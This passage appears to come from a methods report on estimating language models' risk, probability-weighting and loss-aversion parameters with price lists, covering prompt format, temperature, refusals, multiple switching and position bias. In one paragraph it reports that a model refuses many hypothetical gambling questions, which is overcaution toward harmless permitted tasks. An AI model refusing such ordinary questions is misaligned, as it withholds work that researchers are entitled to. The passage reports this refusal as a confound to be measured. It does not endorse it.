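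Some evidence from outside the lists suggests that people's answers to list 3 carry information. Vietnamese participants from villages with higher average incomes were less loss averse, although their own household's income made no detectable difference. Among the Chinese farmers, a λ one standard deviation above the mean was associated with a 12% lower chance of adopting the new cotton at any given time. This result was only marginally significant in the full sample, but it became clearer when Liu excluded the farmers who had chosen only A or only B on every list. The standard deviation of λ was 3.92, larger than the mean, probably in part because the intervals at the top of the list are wide.

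### What rounding did to row 7

The top interval is wider for the models than it was for the farmers. In row 7 of Liu's version, B loses 5.5 yuan and A loses 4, so B adds 1.5 to the loss and the threshold is 14.5/1.5 = 9.67, the same as for the Vietnamese villagers. In Jia and colleagues' table, B loses only $5, so it adds 1 to the loss and the threshold is 50% higher, at 14.5.

Rounding the payoffs raises the midpoint from 7.25 to 9.67 for a respondent with σ = 0 who switches after row 6. A model that gives this answer is therefore assigned the highest λ that a farmer giving the same answer could have had. The calculation is correct for the payoffs the models saw, but the resulting estimate isn't directly comparable with the human average. The largest λ that Jia and colleagues report, 9.16 for Claude 3 Opus, fits a switch after row 6 with σ = 0.505. With the unrounded payoffs, the same answer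 would have given about 7.0.

The other rounding in this list has little effect. Option A's winning amount in row 1 is 12.5 yuan for the farmers and $12 for the models, which raises the first midpoint from 0.97 to 1.00.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* by giving seven other models the villagers' original numbers as dollar amounts. Their last threshold is therefore 9.67. This difference alone could lead two models with the same strong loss aversion to answer row 7 differently in the two studies. For example, at σ = 0 and λ = 12, a respondent takes B in Jia and colleagues' row 7 and A in the original row 7.

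### Losses may have a curvature of their own

The formula uses the same exponent for gains and losses, an assumption Wang and colleagues also make. None of the three lists tests it, because lists 1 and 2 contain no losses and list 3 is needed for λ. The σ in the bottom line of the formula is measured entirely on gains.

If curvature differs between gains and losses, λ can change a lot. A respondent with σ = 0.3 for gains who switches after row 4 has a λ of 2.97 if her curvature for losses is also 0.3. With the same answers, her λ is 2.20 if her curvature for losses is 0.2, and 4.09 if it is 0.4. An error of 0.1 in either direction therefore changes λ far more than an error of 0.3 in a σ that applies to both gains and losses. When σ is shared, the numerator and denominator of the formula shift together, and much of the error cancels.

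λ is independent of the unit of money only if the two exponents are equal, so comparing it across dollars, yuan and thousands of dong depends on the equal-curvature assumption. The respondent with curvatures of 0.3 and 0.2 has a λ of 2.20 on the models' payoffs. Rows 4 and 5 of the villagers' list contain exactly twice those amounts in thousands of dong, and the same switch there would give her a λ of 2.05. If the amounts were written in single dong, her λ would be 1.03, and an analyst would conclude that she is hardly loss averse.

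### An even chance of losing

The decision weights cancel only if a 50% chance of losing gets the same weight as a 50% chance of winning. Otherwise the list measures λ multiplied by the ratio of the two weights.

The pessimistic respondent from the discussion of lists 1 and 2, for example, values money linearly and has no loss aversion, but she gives an even chance of winning a weight of only 0.365. Suppose her pessimism extends to list 3, so that the chance of losing gets the remaining weight of 0.635. She then behaves as if λ were 0.635/0.365 = 1.74 and switches after row 2. An analyst who has already estimated her σ at about 0.3 would report a λ of 1.63. The analyst would be mistaking her pessimism for moderate loss aversion, because either can produce the same switching row.

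### The ten dollars

An experimenter can't reasonably take money from poor farmers, so Liu gave each participant 10 yuan at the start, and no loss on the list exceeds that sum. Jia and colleagues copied this arrangement in their prompt by telling the model that it starts with 10 dollars and adding, "You are going to play with this money."

The value function, however, treats $0 as the point where losses begin. This is correct if the respondent regards the $10 as already hers and counts losing $7 of it as a loss. She may instead add the $10 to every outcome. In row 3, A then leaves her with $10.50 or $8, and B with $25 or nothing. No outcome is then a loss, so λ does not affect her choice. She still has to switch at some row, and the analyst still calculates λ from that row.

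The table below applies the value and weighting formulas to four invented respondents who all think this way. The last column shows what the analyst would report even if they knew σ exactly.

| σ | α | Last row with A | Reported λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 2.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.02 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 3.32 |

Ordinary curvature alone can produce an estimated λ of 2, close to the usual human estimate, for a respondent who sees no losses in the list. The estimate can also be too low. A respondent with σ = 0.5, α = 1 and a true λ of 5 would get the same 2.02 if she added the $10 to her outcomes, because her loss aversion would not affect her choices.

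Liu told the farmers that the 10 yuan was compensation for their time, hoping they would not treat it as a windfall. She noted that if they did, loss aversion would be harder to detect. The calculation supports this for strongly loss-averse farmers, but treating the money as a windfall would make farmers with curved utility and little loss aversion look more loss averse than they are. The models' prompt does not include Liu's explanation, and if anything its wording suggests that the $10 is money provided for gambling.

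Wang and colleagues' printed prompt doesn't mention starting money, which removes this ambiguity, although a model still has nothing of its own to lose. Giving the same model list 3 with and without the $10 would test directly whether it adds the money to its outcomes. If it does, removing the $10 should change its answers, at least if the model has strong loss aversion. Neither study made that comparison.

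## How the lists are put to a language model

Unlike the villagers and farmers, a language model receives a list only as text and replies in text. The experimenter has to decide how many rows to show at once, what kind of reply to ask for and how often to repeat the question. Each of these decisions can change the estimates of σ, α and λ.

### One list as three prompts

List 3 has only seven rows, which makes it convenient for comparing the formats. With a forced single switch, the experimenter shows the whole list and asks for one row number. For the payoffs that Jia and colleagues used, such a prompt could read:

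> Here are seven pairs of gambles. Every win and every loss has a 50% chance.
>
> Row 1. A: win $12 or lose $2. B: win $15 or lose $10.
>
> Row 2. A: win $2 or lose $2. B: win $15 or lose $10.
>
> Row 3. A: win $0.50 or lose $2. B: win $15 or lose $10.
>
> Row 4. A: win $0.50 or lose $2. B: win $15 or lose $8.
>
> Row 5. A: win $0.50 or lose $4. B: win $15 or lose $8.
>
> Row 6. A: win $0.50 or lose $4. B: win $15 or lose $7.
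>
> Row 7. A: win $0.50 or lose $4. B: win $15 or lose $5.
>
> You take A in the first x rows and B in the rest. Reply with x only, a whole number from 0 to 7.

The whole-list format keeps the seven rows and changes the last instruction:

> (The same seven rows.) Choose A or B in each row. Reply with seven letters in row order and nothing else.

In the row-by-row format the model gets one pair at a time. For row 5 the prompt would be:

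> Option A: a 50% chance of winning $0.50 and a 50% chance of losing $4.
>
> Option B: a 50% chance of winning $15 and a 50% chance of losing $8.
>
> Which do you choose? Reply with A or B only.

| Format | A typical reply | Possible replies | Data from 100 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced single switch | 4 | 8 | 100 switching points |
| Whole list | AAAABBB | 128 | 100 patterns of seven choices |
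| Row by row | A | 2 for each row | the share of A in each row |

When a model must give a single switch row, the analyst can always compute a λ from its answer, even if the model picked the row at random. Jia and colleagues, who used this format, also excluded the two ends of each list, so a model that would choose B in every row had to report choosing A in row 1.

The whole-list format can expose random answers. On a seven-row list, only 8 of the 128 possible replies contain no switch or a single switch from A to B, so a model that picked letters at random would produce one of them about 6% of the time. On a 14-row list, the figure is below 0.1%. But the model writes the letters in order, and each letter becomes part of the input for the next. Once it has written AAAAB, two more Bs may follow because they continue the pattern. A reply with at most one switch, from A to B, is therefore weaker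 evidence of a fixed preference than the same seven answers given separately.

Separate answers have a different drawback, because nothing links an answer in one row to an answer in another. Suppose a model switches exactly once in every run, equally often after rows 2, 3, 4 and 5. It then takes A in 75% of runs in row 3, 50% in row 4 and 25% in row 5. An erratic model could take A with the same probabilities but choose independently in each row. If both models answered the whole list, a quarter of the erratic model's replies would contain multiple switching, and none of the first model's would. If they answered each row in a separate conversation, their data would look the same.

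The format also affects how the analyst estimates λ. Averaging the midpoints for these four switching points gives λ = 2.77 at σ = 0. An analyst who has only the shares would look for the row where the model chooses A half the time, which is row 4, where the threshold is 2.42.

### Conversation history, row order and labels

Jia and colleagues put all three lists to the model in one conversation and cleared the history before the next run. The model could therefore see its reply to list 1 when it answered list 2. A model that repeated its number from list 1 would get an α of about 0.7 and appear to overweight small chances. Putting list 2 to the model in a fresh conversation would remove this influence.

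Wang, Lin and colleagues presented the 35 rows one at a time in random order and kept earlier choices in the conversation. They report a maximum of 15 earlier choices in their description of the prompt but 10 in their table of settings. They randomised the order to reduce the effect of a row's position. Random order also hides the structure of the list, so the model can't keep choosing B just because the terms have been improving. But because the model sees its earlier choices, its choice in one row can depend on which rows came before it.

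Some models choose an option more often because of its position or letter, so the order and names of the options matter. Wang, Lin and colleagues labelled the safer option K and the riskier one U, and their printed template for the lotteries puts U first. A model biased towards the first option would therefore look more tolerant of risk than it is. The usual precaution is to ask each question twice, with the options swapped the second time. If a model takes the safer option 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, averaging the two to get 60% removes a constant order bias, and the 40-point gap shows how strong that bias is.

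### Experiments on the format

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of dialogue formats, though it uses budget tasks instead of price lists. In the risk version, the model divided 100 points between two accounts that converted points into money at different rates. One account, chosen at random with equal probability, would then pay out. Each simulation had 25 of these tasks with varying rates, and the researchers ran 100 simulations of each model in each condition.

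One study measured how consistent the model's 25 allocations were with each other. A score of 1 means that some fixed utility function could have produced all of them, and lower scores mean more severe contradictions. In the baseline condition, the model received the tasks one by one in a continuing conversation and could name any allocation. A single-turn condition put all 25 tasks in one prompt. A multiple-choice condition kept the tasks separate but offered 21 allocations in steps of five points.

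| Model | Baseline | All tasks in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

Llama and Qwen, the two small models, became much less consistent under both changes, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed. For comparison, average human scores in similar risk tasks range from 0.881 to 0.980. The models showed the same pattern when they divided points between themselves and another participant.

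In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a comparable weakness in an earlier commercial model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave it 25 budget tasks in each of four domains. When it had to choose from 11 options instead of allocating its budget freely, its average score fell from 0.998 to 0.843 for risk and from 0.999 to 0.780 for food, and it chose allocations at the extremes more often. Human participants' consistency also fell with 11 options, but by less. By 2025, GPT-4o no longer had this problem in the tasks that Wang, Yao and colleagues used.

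These scores do not transfer directly to price lists. Each row offers two gambles rather than 11 or 21 allocations, and if the model is required to give a single switch point, any answer is consistent by construction. But putting many questions in one prompt can also make a small model give inconsistent answers on price lists. If such a model switches several times when shown a whole list, the experimenter should try asking about each row separately before concluding that the model has no stable preference.

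The multiple-choice result raises a problem for every price list, because they all offer fixed options. An open-ended question instead asks for a certainty equivalent directly. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both kinds of question, asking the model for the most it would pay for a gamble and asking it to choose between two gambles. In a second experiment, Wang, Yao and colleagues compared open-ended and multiple-choice answers in simple games, including one about risk. The format significantly changed the answers in 55% of the comparisons and affected all four models in some games. A model can therefore have a perfect consistency score and still express different preferences when the answer format changes.

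A more recent experiment comes much closer to a price list. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered a 50% chance of 20 units of an invented currency against each of eleven sure amounts between 5 and 15 units. They presented the sure amounts either together or in separate conversations, and repeated each question 50 times. They also varied which option came first and whether the model replied by multiple choice, in a structured data format or in free text. The figures below are the largest differences in certainty equivalent, in units of the currency, that each change produced.

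| Model | Amounts together or apart | Order of the options | Reply format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.459 | 0.950 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, although the accompanying text calls it the most stable. The figures measure change, and its figure is the largest. Its shift of 1.459 units is large for a gamble with an expected value of 10. If the model does not distort probabilities, a shift of this size corresponds to the difference between σ = 0 and σ = 0.19.

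Scale alone evidently doesn't remove these effects, since Claude Opus 5 shows them despite being far more capable than the small models that failed in 2025. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the other three models may be stable because they calculate expected values, which are the same however the experimenter arranges the question. If so, stable answers don't necessarily come from a stable attitude to risk.

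Format can also change how decisively a model chooses without changing the option it favours. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark of booking choices, tested six models with a plain prompt and four variants, including structured data and a request to reason before answering. The models still favoured better reviews in every variant and lower prices in all but one case, where the price effect was close to zero. But the format changed how sharply they chose and the dollar values that the researchers inferred from the choices. A similar change on a price list could alter the fitted parameters even if the model still favoured the same option in each row.

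### Temperature and the number of runs

The probabilities from which a model draws its next word depend on a score for each candidate and on the temperature setting, τ, which determines how strongly differences in score affect the draw. If the reply is a single letter and the score for A exceeds the score for B by d, the probability of A relative to B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/τ)).

With d = 1, the model chooses A 73% of the time at τ = 1, 81% at τ = 0.7 and 88% at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches 0, the share approaches 100%. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this rule is equivalent to adding random noise to fixed scores, with τ setting the size of the noise. Economists use the same formula for human choices, but they have to estimate the size of the noise, which the experimenter sets when testing a model.

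In a row where the two scores are equal, the split stays at 50:50 whatever the temperature, but the average from a forced single switch can shift with temperature. Suppose that at τ = 1 a model names row 1 on list 3 in 60% of runs, row 4 in 30% and row 6 in 10%. With σ = 0, its average λ is 2.47. At τ = 0.5 the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%, and the average falls to 1.58. Near τ = 0 the model always names row 1, and its λ is 1.00. The prompt and scores are the same in all three cases, but the estimate goes from clear loss aversion to none.

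Temperature has had smaller effects in experiments on budget tasks. Chen and colleagues found that raising GPT-3.5-Turbo's temperature from 0 to 0.5 and 1 did not significantly change its consistency or average preference estimates, but its curvature estimates became more spread out. Wang, Yao and colleagues also found no effect on consistency between 0 and 1, and recommend using each provider's default setting. Neither result rules out a larger effect on list 3, where a change of one row can raise λ by more than 5.

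More runs give a more precise estimate of the model's average answer under the chosen settings. Wang, Lin and colleagues sampled each of the 35 rows 256 times at a temperature of 0.7, or 8,960 choices per condition. If a model is evenly split on a row, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 256 independent answers and 7 points with 50. Answers from a shared conversation are not fully independent, so the true error can be larger.

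### Reasoning before the answer

A model that can write out its reasoning may calculate the expected value of each option and choose the higher one. Its estimates would then be close to σ = 0, α = 1 and λ = 1. These estimates describe its choices correctly, but any model that calculated expected values correctly and chose by them would get the same ones.

Jia and colleagues told the models not to explain their answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues did the same with the five openly available models in their study and limited each reply to eight words or word pieces. They allowed GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash to reason but prohibited them from calculating expected values. They wanted quick, intuitive answers like those in human experiments, and they acknowledge that the restriction may limit the models artificially. Experimenters also cannot check whether a model followed the restriction unless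 they can read its full reasoning.

The choice between these settings affects the results. Mikaelson and colleagues compared direct answers with answers after written reasoning in fifteen OpenAI models, from the GPT-4 generation to GPT-5.6. In the older models, written reasoning moved the certainty equivalent closer to the expected value, as did showing all the sure amounts together. The researchers could not repeat the comparison across their four frontier models because users cannot switch reasoning off in several of them.

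Differences between an old model's direct answers and a new model's reasoned answers therefore can't be attributed to the models alone. Testing the new model with and without the ban on calculating expected values would at least show how much its σ depends on that instruction. If the difference were large, the estimate would describe the model under the ban and might not apply to ordinary use, where the calculation is allowed.

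### Hypothetical payment

A prompt can include the payment rule from human experiments, although the model will not be paid. The rule makes little sense in the row-by-row format, because each fresh conversation contains only one row.

Wang, Yao and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments on language models, of which four described a hypothetical payment scheme, six did not and two did so in only some tasks. In their own budget tasks, including the scheme had no substantial effect on consistency, but they did not measure attitudes to risk. They still recommend including the usual payment rules so that the instructions match those given to people. This makes the wording comparable but can't reproduce the incentive. The description of the payment matters more for list 3, because a sentence about starting money can determine whether a loss counts as a loss.

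### Refusals and invalid answers

Some replies contain no usable choice. A model may refuse to gamble, explain the options without choosing one, or name a row that doesn't exist. Experimenters usually discard such replies and repeat the question until they have enough valid ones. Only four of the 12 published studies reported how often replies were invalid. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, Chen and colleagues recorded 4.7% invalid responses at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8% at a temperature of 1.

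Discarding refusals is harmless only if the model would otherwise have chosen in the same proportions as in its valid replies. Suppose that in one row a model chooses A in 20% of runs, chooses B in 60% and refuses in 20%. The share of A among the valid replies is 25%. Without refusals, it would have been 40% if they had all replaced choices of A, and 20% if they had all replaced choices of B. In the forced-single-switch format, a refusal removes the answer to the entire list.

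Newer models still have this problem. Mikaelson and colleagues found very high refusal rates in Claude Opus 5.5 and describe its behaviour as extreme risk aversion. That is plausible if a model turns down every gamble, but if it refuses gambling questions in general, its refusals don't show a preference between a gamble and a sure sum. Reporting refusals separately distinguishes these two cases.

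### Runs of one model and samples of people

When 300 farmers answer a list, their answers vary partly because the farmers differ in lasting ways and partly because some are inattentive or undecided. If they answered again a week later, those who switched late the first time would tend to do so again, and the correlation between the two sessions would show how much of the variation was lasting. Runs of one model cannot be tested this way, even if the experimenter treats each run as a separate human subject, as Jia and colleagues did. Run 17 has no lasting traits that would make it resemble run 17 of a second batch. Runs differ because the sampling procedure drew different words or because the experimenter changed something in the prompt, such as the order of the rows.

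Answers that vary as much as people's are not evidence that a model represents a human population. Wang, Yao and colleagues calculated the average standard deviation of each model's answers in their games as a fraction of the possible range. It was 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.054 for GPT-4o, 0.110 for Qwen and 0.218 for Llama, compared with 0.231 for people. They interpreted the wider spread of the two small models, Qwen and Llama, as greater heterogeneity in preferences. But Llama, whose spread was closest to the human figure, was also the least consistent model in the baseline budget tasks, so much of its variation may be noise. Raising the temperature can widen a model's spread further without adding respondents.

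Giving each run an invented age, occupation or education makes the runs differ, but the differences show how the model responds to a description. In the games, such descriptions significantly changed the answers in 35.7% of the comparisons.

With enough runs, almost any difference between a model's average σ and the human average becomes statistically significant, but the small standard error applies only to that model, prompt and temperature. To find out how well the result holds for other wordings, the experimenter has to vary the prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues used 37 rewritten prompts and 31 prompts with an added sentence, such as a remark that a financial adviser would review the answer. For Claude Opus 5, the certainty equivalent varied by about 0.9 units within each set, even after the researchers set aside the most divergent fifth of the results. The standard deviation from repeated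 sampling was only 0.31 units, and more runs of a single prompt would not have revealed the larger variation between prompts.

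## Multiple switching and other answers that reveal no preference

Some replies to a price list have no single switching point. Suppose a respondent takes A in rows 1 to 3, B in row 4, A again in row 5 and B from then on. She has switched three times, and no combination of σ, α and λ fits her answers.

The contradiction does not depend on prospect theory. On lists 1 and 2, option A is the same in every row, while B's higher prize increases with each row. She took B in row 4, so she finds it at least as good as A, but she then took A in row 5 over an even better B. Together, these choices imply that she likes a smaller prize at least as much as a larger one with the same chance of winning. Nobody with fixed preferences who likes more money would choose this way, however they value money or weigh probabilities. The argument also applies to list 3, where only one amount changes from each row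 to the next, always in B's favour.

A single switch from B at the top to A further down breaks the same rule. An analyst who only counts switches will miss it, because one switch looks normal.

In the Holt–Laury list, the chance of the higher prize rises in both options, so A improves along with B, and switching back to A does not by itself show a preference for less money over more. Expected utility theory and prospect theory both still rule out switching back, because a higher chance of the top prizes always makes B more attractive relative to A.

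### How often people switch back

Holt and Laury let respondents choose freely in each of their ten rows. In the first small-stakes list, 28 of 212 respondents (13%) returned from B to A at least once, and 14 did so when they repeated the list at the end. There is no comparable figure for Lists 1 to 3 from Vietnam or China, because the villagers and farmers could switch only once on each list.

Mistakes are one explanation for multiple switching. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes price lists as complex and demanding, and says people may make errors or give up before the end. Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2004), who measured the preferences of Danish adults in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences Using Field Experiments*, instead interpreted repeated switching as a sign that the respondent was indifferent between the options.

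Exact indifference can explain mixed answers in only one row. If a respondent finds A and B equal in row 4, she must prefer B in row 5, where B is better. A longer stretch of mixed answers therefore means she cannot tell which option she prefers, or doesn't care enough to work it out. This is plausible over two or three rows in the middle of list 2, where the villagers' prize rises by only a few thousand dong at a time, but less plausible from row 10 to row 13 of list 1, where the prize more than triples.

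### Small errors and long lists

Even a careful respondent will often produce multiple switching if the list is long enough. Suppose she would switch after row 7 of a 14-row list but picks the wrong option in any row with probability ε, independently of the other rows. Her answers stay consistent if she makes no error, or if her errors only move the switching point. For example, an error in row 7 alone looks like a switch after row 6. The probability of a consistent list is

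(1−ε)^14 × (1 + 2(q + q² + … + q^7)), where q = ε/(1−ε).

With ε = 5%, the first factor is 0.488 and the second is 1.111, so 54% of her lists are consistent. The table gives the results for other error rates, assuming a true switch after row 4 for list 3.

| Error rate per row | Inconsistent answers on a 14-row list | On the 7-row list | On at least one of the three lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 5% | 25% |
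| 2% | 21% | 10% | 44% |
| 5% | 46% | 22% | 77% |
| 10% | 71% | 40% | 95% |

A respondent who has a clear preference and chooses by it 95% of the time can therefore still show a high rate of multiple switching. Rates from lists of different lengths are also hard to compare. If all of Holt and Laury's respondents had been equally error-prone, an error rate of about 1.8% per row would explain the 13% on their first list. The same error rate would produce inconsistent answers on about 19% of 14-row lists.

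The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely in every row. People and models are more likely to err where the options are close in value, and an error next to the switching point often moves that point without adding more switches. Errors concentrated there would cause less multiple switching than the table indicates.

### What the remedies do to the estimates

An analyst can drop an inconsistent reply, reduce it to one switching point, widen the interval or fit a model that allows for errors. The choice can matter a great deal. For example, if the reply on list 3 is AAABABB, with Jia and colleagues' payoffs and σ = 0, the B in row 4 requires λ to be below 2.42, while the A in row 5 requires it to be above 3.63.

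| Treatment | Interval for λ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the reply | none | none |
| Use the first switch to B | 1.81 to 2.42 | 2.11 |
| Use the last switch to B | 3.63 to 4.83 | 4.23 |
| Treat the whole span as indifference | 1.81 to 4.83 | 3.32 |
| Count the A choices (four) | 2.42 to 3.63 | 3.02 |
| Fit errors that are likelier when the options are close in value | one best-fitting value | about 2.8 |

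The last row comes from fitting λ and the size of the errors to the seven choices. The answer changes if errors are assumed to be equally likely in every row. A switch after row 3 or after row 5 requires one error, while a switch after row 4 requires two, so counting the A choices gives the least likely of the three switch points.

Dropping inconsistent replies can discard most of the data. With a 5% error rate per row, an analyst who kept only runs with three consistent lists would lose about 77% of the runs. At that error rate, one in ten consistent replies to a 14-row list with a true switch after row 7 would still have the wrong switching row. Dropping people can also change the makeup of a human sample. Liu found that less educated farmers were more likely to choose only A or only B on all three lists, and inconsistent respondents may differ from the rest in similar ways.

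Using the first switch makes respondents look less risk averse, because a single early mistake ends the run of A choices. With a true switch after row 7 and a 5% error rate, the first switch comes after row 5.8 on average and the last after row 8.2. If both long lists have this true switch and error rate, the lookup formula for the villagers' payoffs gives an average σ of 0.28 from the first switches and 0.52 from the last ones, compared with a true value of 0.40.

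Holt and Laury counted the A choices instead. They justified this by noting that most of the inconsistent respondents still had a clear division between mostly A and mostly B choices, and that dropping inconsistent respondents changed the results very little. Harrison and colleagues also report that the treatment of multiple switchers made little difference to their results. These findings apply to samples with few such respondents and may not hold for a model that switches repeatedly in half its runs.

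Counting is also biased, because errors pull the count towards half the rows, and this distorts the estimate of probability weighting. Consider a respondent with σ = 0.4 and α = 1, who should take A in the first 10 rows of list 1 and the first 4 rows of list 2. With a 20% error rate, she takes A in an average of 8.8 rows of list 1 and 5.2 rows of list 2. Her estimated σ is still 0.4, but her estimated α falls to 0.88. An analyst would conclude that she overweights small probabilities, although she weights them correctly. As her answers approach pure guessing, her estimated α approaches 0.7.

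Forcing a single switch keeps multiple switching out of the data. Harrison and colleagues had respondents name a switching row and then make further choices in finer steps within that interval. They also let respondents say that they did not care which option they got. This answer preserves some of the information that a forced switch loses. Without it, the respondent with the pattern AAABABB has to write 3, 4 or 5, and her λ becomes 2.11, 3.02 or 4.23 with no sign that she was unsure.

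Changing the format to remove inconsistency can also change the preferences the analyst infers. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) reviews experiments that offered people a pair of options either alone or as one row of a price list. People usually chose the safer option more often when they saw the pair alone. If models show the same difference, a model that answers separate rows could look more risk averse than the farmers, who named a row on a full list, partly because of the format.

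### No published rate for models on these lists

Neither of the two studies that gave language models all three lists reports how often the models switched more than once. Jia and colleagues asked only for a row number, so they could not have observed multiple switching. Wang, Lin and colleagues collected a separate choice in each row, so their data could contain it. Their paper reports payoffs, prompts, fitted parameters and measures of fit, but not how often each model chose each option in each row.

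The researchers could easily calculate the missing figure if they had kept the answers from each pass through the 35 rows together. They would put the rows of each list back in order and count the passes in which the model switched back from the riskier option to the safer one. They should report the two long lists separately from list 3, since the same error rate produces about twice as many inconsistent replies on 14 rows as on 7. Separate results for each model and format would also show whether a model contradicts itself less when given the whole list.

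A model's rate would still need to be compared with a human rate. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies in models' dollar valuations, which depended on the form of the question and on the model. Its discussion points out that people are inconsistent too, so a designer should ask whether a model departs from a single utility function more than the people it stands in for. For lists 1 to 3, neither the model rate nor the human rate is available.

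### Inconsistent runs and uneven choice shares

When a model answers the same list many times, an analyst can look for contradictions within each run or compare the share of A choices from row to row. The two checks can give different results.

If every run is consistent, the share of A cannot rise from one row to the next, because every run with an A in row 5 also has an A in row 4. But falling shares do not show that the runs are consistent, because a model that chooses independently in each row can also produce them. If such a model chooses A 95%, 90%, 80%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the time in the seven rows of list 3, about 40% of its complete runs will contain a contradiction.

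If the share of runs choosing A rises from one row to the next, the size of the rise is the minimum share of inconsistent runs. For example, if 45% of runs choose A in row 4 and 60% choose A in row 5, at least 15% must have chosen B in row 4 and then A in row 5. Small rises can occur by chance. If a model is evenly split and gives 256 independent answers per row, the difference between two neighbouring rows has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so a rise of 5 points is weak evidence of inconsistency.

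The temperature setting helps to separate the causes of multiple switching. At a normal temperature, a model can return to A merely because sampling drew the less likely letter. This almost never happens near zero temperature, so a return to A there means that the model's scores shifted toward A as B improved, which is much stronger evidence against a fixed preference.

In a related task, Wang, Lin and colleagues had models choose between a known chance of winning $100, from 5% to 95%, and a chance described in words. A model should choose the known chance more often as it rises, and the known chance it chooses half the time is the probability it assigns to the words. With the phrase "It's undoubtedly to", Qwen2.5-7B's choice counts over 256 trials rose and fell, crossing 50% several times, so the words had no single matching probability. The same model also preferred a 15% chance of $100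 to an option described as "extremely certain" to win.

The researchers suggest that the long, awkward phrases were partly responsible for the failures, and they used short expressions such as "likely" and "doubtful" in the main experiment instead. The failures show that a small model can break the single-crossing pattern, but they occurred with unusual wording, so they do not provide an error rate for lists with numerical probabilities.

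### Consistent rankings, but a bias towards one position

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios in June 2026. Seven had open weights and five were commercial, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. In the main experiment, none of the models reasoned before answering. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies, and the model answered with a single letter.

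All twelve models scored a perfect 1.000 for monotonicity, which in this test meant favouring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. They also did well on transitivity, which meant preferring portfolio X to Z if they preferred X to Y and Y to Z. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four of the models.

These monotonicity scores do not imply a low rate of multiple switching. Before calculating them, the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the results to remove the effect of position. A model passed on a pair if it was more likely to choose the better portfolio than the worse one. A model that chose the better portfolio with 95% probability would therefore pass, even though a 5% error rate per row makes almost half of 14-row lists inconsistent.

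Their continuity test is more like a price list. One portfolio improves in steps from clearly worse to clearly better than a fixed alternative, and the model chooses between them at each step. The twelve models also scored 1.000 on this test, but that score requires only that a model favour the fixed portfolio at some step and the changing one at another. A model that switched back and forth several times would also score 1.000, so the test cannot detect the multiple switching that makes answers to a price list contradictory.

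The position of an option was a much larger problem. When both options were the same portfolio, an unbiased model would choose each letter half the time. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with a split of about 58 to 42, while GPT-4o chose one letter more than 99% of the time. The choice between identical portfolios has no consequences, so the researchers also measured how often position determined the choice between different portfolios. They checked whether each of the seven open models chose the same letter after the portfolios swapped places.

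| Type of comparison | Share of choices fixed by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| Higher return in exchange for higher risk | 14% |
| Equal value according to the model's fitted preferences | 42% |

Position mattered most where the options were close in value. On a price list, those are the rows around the switching point, and the answers there determine the estimate. Whether the bias is visible depends on how the experimenter orders the options. Suppose a model would switch after row 7 without any bias but always takes the first option in rows 6 to 9. It then switches after row 9 if A comes first throughout, and after row 5 if B does. Both sets of answers are consistent, so neither reveals the bias on its own. If the same happens on lists 1 and 2 with the villagers' payoffs, the estimated σ is 0.6 with A first and 0.2 with B first.

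If the experimenter randomises the order separately in each row, the model is equally likely to choose A or B in each of rows 6 to 9. Only five of the 16 equally likely patterns contain at most one switch, so 69% of the lists would show multiple switching. The model is equally biased in all three arrangements, but only the randomised one reveals the bias within a single list. If option A always came first, a low rate of multiple switching is therefore weak evidence of a stable preference.

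Written reasoning did not remove the bias in the four small open models that Buchanan and Foster tested with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of choosing the first of two equally good options rose from 54% to 93%. Qwen3 8B switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. These results may not apply to larger models trained to reason at length.

In extreme cases, a model's position bias leaves no preference to measure. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) examined choices between hotel offers that differed in price, view and other features. Some smaller models favoured one position so strongly that the researchers could not fit a choice model to their answers. Three other models also had an order bias, but their fitted preferences remained similar when the options changed places. On a price list with A always first, a model that always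 took the first option would choose A in every row, and its answers would be consistent.

### The middle row

A model that names the middle row of every list is also consistent. With the payoffs that Jia and colleagues used, an answer of 7 on lists 1 and 2 puts σ between 0.31 and 0.41 (midpoint 0.36) and α between 0.65 and 0.76 (midpoint 0.70). List 3 has seven rows, so the middle answer could be 3 or 4. At σ = 0.36, these give a λ of 2.0 or 3.0.

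| Respondent | σ | α | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names rows 7, 7 and 3 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| Names rows 7, 7 and 4 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 3.0 |
| Vietnamese villagers, average | 0.37 to 0.41 | 0.74 | 2.63 |
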